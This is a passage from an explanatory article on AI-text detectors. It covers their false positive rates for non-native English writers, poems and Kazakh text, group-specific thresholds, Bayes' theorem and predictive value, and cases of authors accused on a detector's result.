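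The researchers then had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's and simplify those in the American essays. The table shows the average share of essays that the seven detectors flagged.

| Essays | As written | After ChatGPT changed the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61.2% | 11.8% (richer words) |
| American eighth-graders | 5.2% | 56.7% (simpler words) |

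These figures are from the preprint. The published version gives 61.3% for the original TOEFL essays, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English speakers'* (2023).

At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, all seven would have flagged at most about three essays. So the detectors mostly made their mistakes on the same writers. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

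Liang and colleagues say this happens because people tend to use a smaller range of words and simpler grammar in a second language, which makes their writing more predictable. They also studied 1,574 papers that were submitted to a machine-learning conference before ChatGPT's launch and later accepted. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries were more predictable (they had lower perplexity), even after the researchers controlled for the papers' review scores, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

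TOEFL candidates and American 13-year-olds differ in much more than their first language, so comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of language alone. The vocabulary experiment is better evidence because it changed the words in the same essays. Absurdly, the detectors in that experiment were much less likely to flag the TOEFL essays after a chatbot had edited them.

The samples were small, and most of the seven detectors were built on GPT-2, which was already four years old. The study shows that several detectors in use in 2023 were unfit for judging non-native writers, but it doesn't show how accurately the detectors of 2026 classify their work.

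### What has changed since

Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the same 91 essays, though they are few and the company could have trained on them.

Other tests used texts that are less likely to be in a detector's training data. Requarth describes a 2026 paper in which researchers in Brussels ran Pangram on 40 master's theses that non-native English speakers had submitted to their own faculty before 2019. Pangram flagged none. With only 40 authors, the 95% upper bound on the share of such theses it would flag is about 7%. That rules out a rate near the 61% found in 2023, but not one well above Pangram's average.

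The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied provide a larger test. Roughly half of the applicants came from institutions outside the United States, and 1,580 reported scores from TOEFL or IELTS, which are both tests of English proficiency. The researchers found no evidence of a higher FPR for international applicants or for people who had taken these tests, but there were so few false positives that a modest difference would be hard to detect. Applicants to a competitive master's programme also probably write better English than many language learners.

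Pangram gives its own FPR for second-language English as 0.032%, compared with about 0.01% in general. The company says the difference is not significant. On essays of at least 300 words from datasets that Turnitin had used for its own evaluation, Pangram reports these rates:

| Writers | Pangram | Turnitin |
|---|---|---|
| Second-language English | 0.02% | 1.4% |
| First-language English | 0.00% | 1.3% |

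Pangram has an obvious interest in this comparison with a rival. But neither detector shows a gap between native and non-native writers nearly as large as the one in 2023, and Turnitin's false positive rate differs far more from Pangram's than it does between those two groups.

The detectors Liang and colleagues tested had the worst error rates for students who learned English later, but the evidence on Pangram and GPTZero doesn't support this as a rule for every detector. Many people still describe the bias as general. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, acknowledges that error rates vary widely between tools but says they are worst for these students.

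### Free detectors and unsupported languages

Some detectors that anyone can download still judge non-native writing very badly. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 public detectors, none of them a leading commercial product, on manuscripts from an academic editing service. Non-native speakers wrote the manuscripts, and native speakers then edited them. The table gives the FPRs of six of the detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022.

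| Detector | Original manuscript | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Whether an author is flagged could depend almost entirely on which detector is used. But the study has no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show that any of these detectors is biased against non-native speakers. Log-rank flagged every manuscript, which suggests that its threshold was useless for academic writing by anyone. Some of the low rates may come from detectors that rarely flag anything.

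The editing results only partly fit the explanation from 2023. If detectors flag non-native writers for sounding non-native, a native speaker's corrections should reduce the number of manuscripts flagged. MAGE did flag fewer after editing, but Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on word probabilities, flagged more, possibly because correcting a grammatical mistake makes a sentence more predictable, whereas ChatGPT had replaced common words with rarer ones. The editing service let its editors use AI tools to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite, and one of the paper's authors works for the service.

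Detectors can also wrongly flag human writing in languages they don't support. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested five public detectors trained on English on 1,530 Kazakh passages written before ChatGPT. One detector flagged 81.4% of them, and another flagged 79.6% of the student reports and essays in the sample. A third had an FPR of 0.0% but caught no machine text. Even with thresholds reset on Kazakh writing for an FPR of 1%, none of the five caught more than 1.3% of the machine-written passages.

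Ozaman, a native Kazakh speaker, checked 52 of the human passages and judged only 33 to be valid, because others were broken or read like machine translation. The detector with the highest false positive rate still flagged 28 of those 33. In October 2026, Turnitin, GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram did not list Kazakh as a supported language, so a teacher who wanted to check a Kazakh essay might well have used one of the free detectors.

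Training on Kazakh text helped greatly, but it introduced a bias against short texts. At its default threshold, one of Ozaman's detectors flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages and 24.4% of 50-word excerpts. It had partly learned to treat short length as a sign of machine writing, because the machine-written passages in its training data tended to be shorter than the human ones. Ozaman's final detector uses different thresholds for different lengths. It flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of machine text from models whose output it had trained on, although Ozaman had seen test results before settling on the design.

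### Poems and stray text

The kind of writing can matter more than the writer's first language. Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.49% of 12,769 human poems. On long creative prose in English, Masrour and colleagues report a rate of 0.01%, or one text out of 10,495. The rate for poems is about 50 times the rate for prose, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Emi and colleagues reported that version 3.1, released four months earlier, had flagged 3.50% of the same number of poems. A poet's risk of being flagged therefore fell by a factor of seven between the two versions, so a poet accused in the spring of 2026 would need to know which version the accuser had used.

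Some other differences between genres are too uncertain to rely on. Academic writing translated by Google had an FPR of 0.17%, compared with 0.02% for academic writing in English. But the test included only 600 translated texts, so 0.17% is one false flag. Even if the true rate were 0.02%, a sample of that size would contain at least one false flag about 11% of the time.

Text outside the main prose can also lead to false positives. Masrour and colleagues warn that reference sections, tables of contents and bullet-point lists are more likely to cause them, and advise users to remove headers and footers first. The admissions study suggests that this is worth doing. Before running the detectors, Isley and colleagues removed essay questions, headers and formatting left over from file conversion. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. The essays span all six years,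 so some of the original AI labels may have been correct, but an applicant's label shouldn't depend on whether this extra text was removed.

### When "Mixed" counts as a flag

Pangram and GPTZero almost never labelled the admissions essays from before ChatGPT "AI", but they labelled many more "Mixed". The table gives the range of yearly FPRs for 2020 to 2022, including GPTZero's verdicts at any confidence level. An applicant counts as flagged if the detector flagged at least one of their essays.

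| | Only "AI" counts | "AI" or "Mixed" counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.1, essays | 0.0% to 0.1% | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| Pangram 3.1, applicants | 0.2% to 0.5% | 6.3% to 11.9% |
| GPTZero, essays | 0.3% to 0.4% | 1.0% to 1.6% |
| GPTZero, applicants | 1.3% to 1.8% | 4.7% to 6.8% |

An admissions office that treated "Mixed" as evidence of cheating would have wrongly suspected up to 12% of applicants in a single year. The detector's vendor can still truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, because that rate is for a different verdict. The highest figures are from 2022, when the deadline was one day after ChatGPT's release, but the researchers assume that hardly anyone had used a language model by then.

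The same figures suggest that most of the false positives in 2020 were bad luck with a particular essay rather than the result of a person's consistent style. Pangram labelled 1.4% of essays "AI" or "Mixed" that year. About 1.4% of applicants would have received a flag if these essays had all come from a few people whose every essay looked suspicious, and about 6.8% if the errors had been independent. The actual figure was 6.3%. A few applicants could still have a persistently high risk, since they would barely change the total.

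### Does each group need its own threshold?

If groups of writers have different FPRs, it may seem unfair to use one threshold for everyone. Garland, whose limits for individual students came up earlier, argues that a university should set a separate threshold for each group of students and type of assignment. The argument uses a bound for the pooled writing of a group:

group's FPR ≥ sensitivity − TV between the group's writing and the machine's

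This is the 2023 bound, rearranged and applied to one group. If a detector catches 80% of machine-written essays, and the total variation distance (TV) between those essays and the group's own is 0.7, the detector must wrongly flag at least 10% of the group's essays. No detector with the same sensitivity can have a lower minimum, because TV depends only on the writing.

The mathematics is correct, but it's unclear whether any real group has such a low TV. Garland's main evidence is that the detectors of 2023 flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays, which Garland takes to show that many non-native writers produce text that detectors can't distinguish from a machine's. But that result could equally come from bad detectors. Garland warns elsewhere in the paper that a classifier's failure to separate two kinds of text doesn't prove that they are close.

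In the Kazakh study, one of the English-trained detectors had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, while a detector trained on Kazakh reached 0.998 on the same passages. Ozaman cautions that part of the Kazakh-trained detector's score comes from differences in form between the human and machine passages. Even so, someone who had tried only the English-trained detector would have badly overestimated how much the human and machine passages overlap.

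Garland also cites older estimates that put the TV between human and GPT-3 writing at 0.2 to 0.4, but these don't support Garland's inference that some students are probably within 0.1 of the machine. The paper's appendix shows that the average distance of individual students from the machine is at least as large as the distance for their pooled writing. A pooled TV of 0.3 is therefore compatible with every student being at least 0.3 away.

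For the best current detectors, the bound may not restrict anything. If Pangram catches 97% of machine-written essays and flags 0.03% of those by second-language writers, as published tests roughly suggest, then the total variation distance (TV) for second-language writers is at least about 0.97, and the bound allows a false positive rate of zero. Garland accepts that the bound is "vacuous" for a group whose writing a classifier can easily distinguish from AI text. But a high TV for the group doesn't protect every member, because a few people who write very much like a machine would hardly change it.

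Groups can still have different FPRs at the same threshold. Suppose that a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for native speakers' essays, 1 for learners' essays and 6 for machine essays. A threshold of 3.72 gives native speakers an FPR of 0.01% and learners an FPR of 0.33%. Raising the threshold to 4.72 lowers the learners' FPR to 0.01%, but the detector then misses 10% of machine essays instead of 1%.

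If the machine essays had a mean of 8, the detector would miss only 0.05% of them at the stricter threshold, and one threshold would work very well for both groups. Whether a single threshold is good enough therefore depends on the detector.

To use separate thresholds, a university has to decide which group each student belongs to, and a student in a group with a high threshold can more easily get away with submitting a chatbot's essay. To be 95% confident that one group's false positive rate is below 1%, the university also needs about 300 human-written essays from that group, with none flagged by the detector. Four language backgrounds, five degree programmes and three types of assignment make 60 combinations, which would require 18,000 essays. Checking for a rate below 0.1% would require ten times as many.

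Garland's practical advice is still sound. Before using a detector, a university should run it on confirmed human writing from each group of students and count the flags. This test requires no assumption about the total variation distance between human and AI text, and even a few hundred essays would have shown that the detectors of 2023 wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

### Human writing edited by AI

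Competent detectors have their highest flag rates on texts that a person wrote and a language model then edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of each and make it sound more human. The table shows the share that each detector flagged (scored at least 0.5).

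| Abstracts | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015, original | 0% | 0% |
| 2013 to 2015, edited by Gemini | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| 2023 to 2025, original | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023 to 2025, edited by Gemini | 80.1% | 48.5% |

Karr and colleagues call the rates for edited abstracts an "AI-assisted false-positive risk", because a person did the research and wrote the original abstract. If a university lets students polish their own writing with AI, a flag on a polished essay can get a student into trouble for something the rules allow.

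But the detector was right that a machine had worked on these texts. The prompt required at least some changes and didn't limit them to grammar, so Gemini probably wrote many of the words in the edited abstracts. Karr and colleagues say the figure is not an FPR "on unmodified human writing". Elsewhere in the paper, they label the same abstracts as AI and count the 35.6% that Pangram didn't flag as misses. The 64.4% is therefore an FPR if the edited abstracts count as human-written and a sensitivity if they count as machine-written. Quoting it as Pangram's false-positive rate without mentioning Gemini misleads readers.

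The flags on recent original abstracts are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows which authors used AI. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent abstracts in chemistry, 9.6% in computer science, 24.1% in political science and 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues suggest that detectors are sensitive to the long and academic words common in the humanities and social sciences. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which presumably also contained many long words. More AI use by recent authors seems a likelier explanation for most of the difference, though theologians' style could also have changed.

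Research on letters to a dermatology journal had similar results. *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) reports that detectors flagged 75% to 85% of the letters after AI had polished them for readability, whatever the authors' language background. The detectors had classified 97% to 100% of the letters as human before polishing, according to *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025). Du and Koga object that the study treated authors at American institutions as native speakers, though many may not be. This weakens the comparison between language groups but not the finding that polishing leads to flags.

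Newer detectors try to distinguish writing polished with AI from writing generated entirely by AI. In Pangram's own test on student writing edited with Grammarly, Apple Intelligence or Gemini, version 4 labelled 0.01% of the texts as fully AI-written, down from 0.18% for the previous version, according to figures that Kharisma reproduces. These rates aren't comparable with the 64.4%, because they leave out "AI-assisted" verdicts and the edits may have been lighter. But they suggest that a university can avoid most flags on polished writing by ignoring every verdict except "fully AI".

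A university that counts every flag against students is much more likely to penalise one who openly polishes an essay with AI than one who has a chatbot write it and disguises the result. Pangram and GPTZero each flagged fewer than 5% of the AI-edited and AI-written abstracts after Karr and colleagues ran them through a humanizer called Undetectable AI.

The main way detectors still disadvantage non-native writers may be by flagging work they were allowed to polish with AI. In one programme's 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The programme had banned AI, so those flags were mostly evidence of rule-breaking. But if international students also use AI more where a university allows it for polishing, they will get more flags for permitted work, even from a detector that flags everyone's unaided writing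 at the same rate.

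## How likely is a flagged text to be machine-written?

The probability that a flagged text is machine-written depends on the detector's error rates and on how common machine-written texts are among those it checks. A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 means that the detector flags about one of every 10,000 human-written texts. A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know a different number, the share of flagged texts that are human-written. The two can be very different, just as nearly all professional basketball players are tall but very few tall people play basketball professionally.

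People often confuse a detector's false positive rate (FPR), the chance that it flags a human-written text, with the chance that a flagged text is human-written. Describing Pangram's FPR of 1 in 10,000, veryfineprint wrote that there is "only a one in ten thousand chance" that a person wrote a text Pangram labels as AI. Statisticians call this mistake transposing the conditional, and lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy. In veryfineprint's own experiment, people had written all 45 of the scanned books, so if Pangram had flagged a page of their prose, the chance that a human wrote that page would have been 100%.

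Pangram makes a milder version of the same mistake. It says Turnitin's advertised FPR of 1 in 200 means one wrongly flagged student for every 200 papers a teacher checks. That is right only if students wrote all the papers themselves. If a chatbot wrote half of them, the detector would wrongly flag about one paper in 400.

### Bayes' theorem

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 1% of which are machine-written, using a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% FPR. The detector flags 95 of the 100 machine-written essays and 99 of the 9,900 human-written ones. Only 95 of its 194 flags are correct, so its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, is 49%.

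For a base rate b, a sensitivity s and an FPR f, the same calculation gives

PPV = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

The top of the fraction is the share of all texts that are machine-written and flagged, and the bottom is the share that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly. This is a form of Bayes' theorem, a rule for reversing conditional probabilities.

The theorem is simpler in terms of odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and

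odds after the flag = odds before the flag × s/f

The odds that a text is machine-written are b/(1 − b) before a flag and PPV/(1 − PPV) after it. A flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, s/f, which is how many times more probable a flag is for a machine-written text than for a human-written one. For this detector the ratio is 95, so a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 95:99, slightly worse than even. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the base rate, so it measures the strength of the evidence separately from how common AI use is.

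The table gives the PPV of three detectors, each with a sensitivity of 95%.

| FPR | Likelihood ratio | PPV if 0.1% of texts are machine-written | PPV if 1% are | PPV if 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2% | 16% | 95% |
| 1% | 95 | 9% | 49% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |

Schnell uses the detector with a 5% false positive rate to show how much the base rate matters. With the same error rates, about five in six of its flags are wrong in one setting and about one in 20 in another.

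At an FPR of 0.01%, which is roughly what the best current detectors achieve on ordinary prose, most flags are correct in most settings. Even if only one text in 1,000 is machine-written, nine in ten flags are correct. The common objection that most flags must be wrong because most writers are honest can easily be true at an FPR of 1% or 5%.

Most base rates today seem to be much higher than one in 1,000. In the terms after ChatGPT's launch, Pangram rated between 6% and 42% of the sampled responses in Reagle's course as AI or "Mixed". In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran Pangram on the titles and abstracts of computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. It flagged 43.3% of the review papers from 2025, which summarise other research, and 23.3% of the other papers from that year. At a base rate of 6%, about one in 600 flags from a detector with a sensitivity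 of 95% and an FPR of 0.01% would be wrong. veryfineprint's figure of one in 10,000 would be correct if about 51% of texts were machine-written.

### A limit that doesn't need the base rate

Wheeler (2026), in *pangram is good*, points out that nobody can know the true share of AI writing in a real collection of texts. But the detector's own flags set a limit on how many of them are wrong. False positives can't make up more than a share f of all the texts, so if the detector flags a share r of them,

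share of flags that are wrong ≤ f / r

In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, GPTZero wrongly flagged an average of 0.8% of applicants in the three cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, counting only its high-confidence "AI" verdicts. In 2025 it flagged 56%. If its false positive rate hadn't changed, at most 1.4% of the flagged applicants (0.8/56) had written all their essays themselves.

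The same limit shows why the base-rate objection was stronger in 2023. Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023) reports that in the first weeks after Turnitin released its detector, 3.5% of 38 million submissions scored at least 80% AI. Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 1%. If 1% of human-written papers had scored that high, up to 29% of those flags would have been wrong. The real share was probably lower, because the 1% also covered papers with lower scores, but teachers could not calculate that share.

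### When a very low FPR is not enough

A detector with a sensitivity of 95% and an FPR of 0.01% needs a base rate of about 1% to reach a PPV of 99%. If nearly all writers are honest, the PPV can be far lower. Suppose students write an exam on locked-down computers in a supervised room, and only one in 10,000 manages to use a chatbot. About half of the detector's flags would then be wrong. Practically all flags on essays from before 2022 would be wrong.

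A detector can also lower its own PPV by discouraging cheating. In spring 2026, Reagle told students that Pangram would check every reading response, and gave zeros for the ones AI had written. Pangram flagged 6% of the responses, down from 42% the term before. If those shares are close to the true base rates, the PPV of a detector with an FPR of 1% and a sensitivity of 95% would have fallen from 98.6% to 86%. With the same sensitivity and an FPR of 0.01%, the change would hardly matter, since the share of flags that were wrong would have risen from about one in 6,900 to one in 600.

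An author whose own FPR is higher than average is also less well protected than the overall PPV suggests. In the earlier example of a university where 5% of students have an FPR of 1% and the others have one of 0.01%, the average is about 0.06%. If 10% of essays in both groups are machine-written and the sensitivity is 95%, these are the PPVs:

| Students | FPR | PPV | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
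| All | 0.06% | 99.4% | 1 in 180 |
| Low-risk 95% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,060 |
| High-risk 5% | 1% | 91% | 1 in 12 |

The university could truthfully say that 99.4% of its flags are correct, but for students in the high-risk group only 91% are. Usually neither the student nor the university knows who belongs to that group.

The kind of writing also affects how likely a flagged text is to be machine-written. Wheeler cites an independent test in which Pangram's false positive rate on legal briefs was 1 in 800. If 1% of briefs are machine-written and the detector catches 95% of those, a flagged brief has an 88% chance of being machine-written, compared with 99% if the false positive rate were 1 in 10,000. The 1 in 800 figure may come from a single error, in which case the true rate could be several times higher or much lower.

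How far the score is above the threshold matters too. The likelihood ratio s/f is an average over all flagged texts, and a text that only just gets a flag provides much weaker evidence. Suppose the scores follow two bell curves whose means are d = 6 standard deviations apart, as in the earlier example. A threshold of t = 3.72 gives an FPR of 0.01% and a sensitivity of about 99%, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is about 9,900. For a text whose score is exactly at the threshold, the likelihood ratio is

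exp(dt − d²/2) = exp(6 × 3.72 − 18) ≈ 75

If 1% of texts are machine-written, a flagged text that scores just above the threshold has only a 43% chance of being one of them. This figure assumes that scores follow bell curves, which real scores don't do exactly. Very few flagged texts are this close to the threshold, but a teacher who sees only the word "AI" can't tell a borderline flag from a clear one.

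### How many students would get a false flag?

Even a detector with a high PPV can flag many innocent people if it checks enough texts. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) gives the example of the 75,000 papers the university submitted to Turnitin in 2022. At Turnitin's claimed FPR of 1%, its detector could have wrongly labelled around 750 of them as partly AI-written. This assumes all the papers were human-written, which is reasonable because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022.

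Northern Illinois University makes the same calculation for the whole United States. If each of 2.235 million first-year students writes ten essays without AI, a false positive rate of 1% would produce 223,500 false flags. At Pangram 4's reported rate of one in 24,000, there would be about 930 false flags nationally and three at Vanderbilt.

Judging how reliable a flag is requires counting the correct flags as well as the false ones. If 10% of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers had been machine-written, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 95% would have produced 675 false flags and 7,125 correct ones.

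Requarth reports in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimated that 5% to 10% of students would face a false accusation at some point in four years if instructors ran all their written work through Pangram's detector. Narayanan accepted Pangram's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and assumed that a student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of writing in that time.

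To derive this, let p be the FPR and n the number of works that a student writes without AI. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of the n works is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0001, the chance of at least one false flag is 4.9% for 500 works and 9.5% for 1,000. The chance of a false accusation is the same only if instructors act on every flag.

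This doesn't contradict the high PPVs in the table. Suppose that 10,000 students submit 500 works each, and that 10% of the works are machine-written. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% and an FPR of 0.01% would make 475,000 correct flags and 450 wrong ones, so 99.9% of its flags would be correct. But a student who never used AI would still have about a one in 20 chance of being falsely flagged before graduating. The PPV matters most to someone judging a single flag, but a university deciding whether to check every work also needs Narayanan's calculation.

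A student's chance of being falsely flagged depends heavily on how many pieces they submit. In *AI Detectors and the Hidden Cost of False Accusations*, Penn (2026) assumes that a student submits 45 to 60 pieces of writing a year, or at most 240 in four years. With a false positive rate of 0.02%, which Penn takes from Pangram's marketing, a student who submits 60 pieces has a 1.2% chance of a false flag each year. Penn multiplies this by the 18 to 19 million college students in the United States and gets about 200,000 expulsions a year, but only by assuming that every university uses Pangram and severely punishes every student it flags.

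A count as high as 500 to 1,000 presumably includes many short answers to individual problems. Emi advises against screening very short responses, mathematics and very formulaic text. If following that advice leaves 100 of a student's essays to check over four years, the chance of falsely flagging at least one is 1.0% at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and 0.4% at 1 in 24,000.

### What if the same people keep getting flagged?

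Narayanan's calculation also assumes that every student has the same FPR. The table shows what happens if 10,000 students each write 500 works without AI and the detector produces 500 false positives in total, distributed differently among the students.

| Who gets the false positives | Students with at least one | False flags per flagged student |
|---|---|---|
| Every student has the same risk | 488 | about 1 |
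| Half fall on ten students, half on everyone else | about 257 | about 25 for the ten, 1 for the others |
| All fall on ten students | 10 | 50 |

The average FPR is 0.01% in all three cases. For a given average, differences between writers can only reduce the number who get a false flag, so Narayanan's figure is close to a maximum. But the harm to those who are flagged can be much worse. An instructor would probably overlook one flag in four years, but a student with 50 would look like a habitual cheat.

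Penn acknowledges that a detector's errors aren't independent and that some writers have a much higher risk than others. Penn's 1.2% is therefore probably too high as a share of all students and too low as the risk for those writers. In the 2020 admissions essays, most false positives seemed to be due to chance, but a few people may still have had a persistently high risk.

### Searching until a detector flags something

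The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ also applies when a critic goes looking for AI writing. If the critic runs one text by each of 10,000 honest authors through a detector with an FPR of 1 in 10,000, the detector has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of them. If the critic then posts a screenshot and says that the odds of this happening to an honest author are 1 in 10,000, the figure is misleading because it applies to an author chosen before the test, and the critic chose this one because of the flag.

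The error is easy to make with a prolific author. veryfineprint estimates that Stephen King has published about 11.4 million words, which Pangram would divide into roughly 32,000 segments. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per segment, Pangram would flag about three of them even if King wrote every word. Someone who published only those three segments could make King look guilty, but the other 31,997 would be strong evidence that a chatbot hadn't written the books. If one had, a detector with 95% sensitivity would have flagged about 30,000 segments.

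An accuser can also try different detectors until one flags the text. In the 2023 study of TOEFL essays, 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one of seven detectors, so an accuser who tried all seven and reported only a flag could have wrongly accused almost every student. Trying different versions of the same detector gives the accuser more chances to get a flag. Requarth quotes James Taranto of the *Wall Street Journal*, who reran three of the newspaper's opinion pieces that researchers had listed as containing AI text. Pangram now rated one 100% human and another 44% AI.

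Flags from a large scan can still be reliable. Requarth describes a study that used Pangram to scan 250,000 newspaper articles and reported AI-generated text in 9% of American news. If Pangram flagged 9% of the 250,000 articles, or 22,500, and its FPR is 1 in 10,000, at most 25 flags would be wrong and the PPV would be at least 99.9%. But the researchers also made the results publicly searchable, so if those rates are right, up to 25 human-written articles could be listed as AI-written.

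Several flags on one author are less likely to be due to chance than a single flag. Requarth quotes a post by Spero, who said that Pangram had fetched 871 articles by one journalist from the past six years and classified nine from a two-week period as fully AI-generated. With an FPR of 1 in 10,000, 871 human-written articles would produce at least one false positive about 8% of the time, but nine independent false positives would be practically impossible. Even so, the journalist might have a style that Pangram consistently mistakes for AI, or might have used AI to edit human drafts rather than to write the articles.

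Checking only essays that already seem suspicious can also raise the PPV, because the base rate is higher among them. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers a set of essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Among the essays that the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero had classified 67.8% that way, so the officers' suspicion had a likelihood ratio of only about 2. Suspicion helps even less if it comes from the prose style, because a person who writes like a chatbot is more likely both to look suspicious to a teacher and to be falsely flagged.

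### Why estimates for large groups can still be accurate

A detector that is too unreliable for accusing individuals can still measure how common AI writing is. The share of texts that it flags, r, is made up of correct flags and false positives:

r = bs + (1 − b)f

If the FPR and the sensitivity are known, this can be solved for the base rate:

b = (r − f) / (s − f)

The share of texts that are machine-written can be estimated from the share flagged, using what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a detector with an FPR of 5% and a sensitivity of 80% flags 20,000 of 100,000 web pages. The formula gives a base rate of (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 20%. About 4,000 of the flags are therefore wrong, though the calculation doesn't identify which ones. If the errors are independent, chance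 would rarely change that number by more than about 120.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, published in October 2026, used a more elaborate version of this method on 5.1 million pages archived between 2019 and 2026. It relied mainly on an open-source detector from Pangram. The researchers set the detector's threshold to give an FPR of 1% on test texts, but on real pages from before 2022 it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages in English and another language.

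Pangram 4 found no AI writing on any of the 1,593 pages that the open-source detector flagged in the sample of 20,100 described earlier. Those flags were therefore almost certainly false positives rather than early machine-written pages.

The researchers had measured false positives on the same kinds of pages, so they could correct for them. They estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. For bilingual pages, the estimate was 20.2%. If the open-source detector still had a false positive rate of 28.5% on those pages, more than half of its flags there would be wrong even if it caught every AI page. Such a flag could not justify accusing the owner of a bilingual website, but the estimate for all bilingual pages can still be accurate.

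The researchers also ran an older open-source method, Binoculars, on the English and bilingual pages. Among the 1.77 million of these pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged the same 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their false positives were independent. The researchers didn't use Pangram 4 as a third detector in their estimate, partly because it tended to miss the same AI texts as the open-source Pangram model. Treating the two Pangram models as independent would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

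Elazar and Antoniak estimated the share of AI-written papers in a group from how often certain adjectives occur, without classifying individual papers. On computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when the true share was close to zero, this method gave 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for the rest. After correcting for this, they estimated that 28.2% of review papers and 18.9% of other papers were AI-written in 2025. Pangram, which had no false positives on their sample from the earlier years, gave higher figures for 2025, 43.3% and 23.3%. Both methods gave a higher share for review papers, but their estimates differ considerably, so correcting for false positives doesn't remove every source of error.

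Requarth originally argued that Pangram was good only for studying population trends. In April 2026, after going back to the technical literature and talking to researchers, Requarth withdrew that claim and accepted that Pangram is also quite accurate on individual texts that are fully AI-generated. Subtracting false positives makes a large difference for a detector that wrongly flags 8% of human pages, but almost none for one that wrongly flags 2 in 20,100.

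The correction works only if the FPR measured on old texts still applies to new ones. The web researchers let the error rates in their model change after 2021, but they had no recent pages known to be human-written. If people have started to write more like chatbots since then, the detectors' FPRs may have risen by more than the model allows, and some of the apparent growth in AI writing would be false positives. The correction can also fail when AI writing is rare. If a detector flags 1.2% of texts and its FPR is somewhere between 0.8% and 1.2%, the true share of AI texts could be zero.

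## What has happened to authors accused on a detector's result?

Some accused authors have lost a book deal and others have kept a major prize, but in most of the disputes below the public evidence doesn't show whether AI wrote the text. An author's denial doesn't settle the question, because anyone who used AI has an obvious reason to deny it, and honest authors often can't prove they wrote the text themselves.

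A denial therefore changes the odds very little. If all innocent authors and 80% of those who had used AI would deny using it, a denial multiplies the odds of AI use by 0.8, for example from 10 to 1 down to 8 to 1.

Nobody can estimate a detector's false positive rate from these cases either, because that requires knowing how many human-written texts the detector scanned and how many of those it flagged. The press covers flags on prizewinners and well-known writers, especially when the writer disputes them, but not the far larger number of texts that a detector cleared or the flags that an author quietly accepted.

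Some false positives are easy to confirm. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) gives the example of the science blogger Janelle Shane, who tested excerpts from her book in late 2022. The book came out in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, but one detector labeled a passage machine-written with 98.7% confidence. The authors below were all accused over texts from 2025 or 2026, when anyone could use a chatbot, so the date of the text can't clear them.

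### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette, one of the five biggest trade publishers, released it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for April 2026. Readers complained online about nonsensical metaphors and repetitive phrasing, and many suspected a chatbot. In January 2026, a YouTube reviewer called Frankie spent two hours and 40 minutes going through the prose and arguing that it was AI slop.

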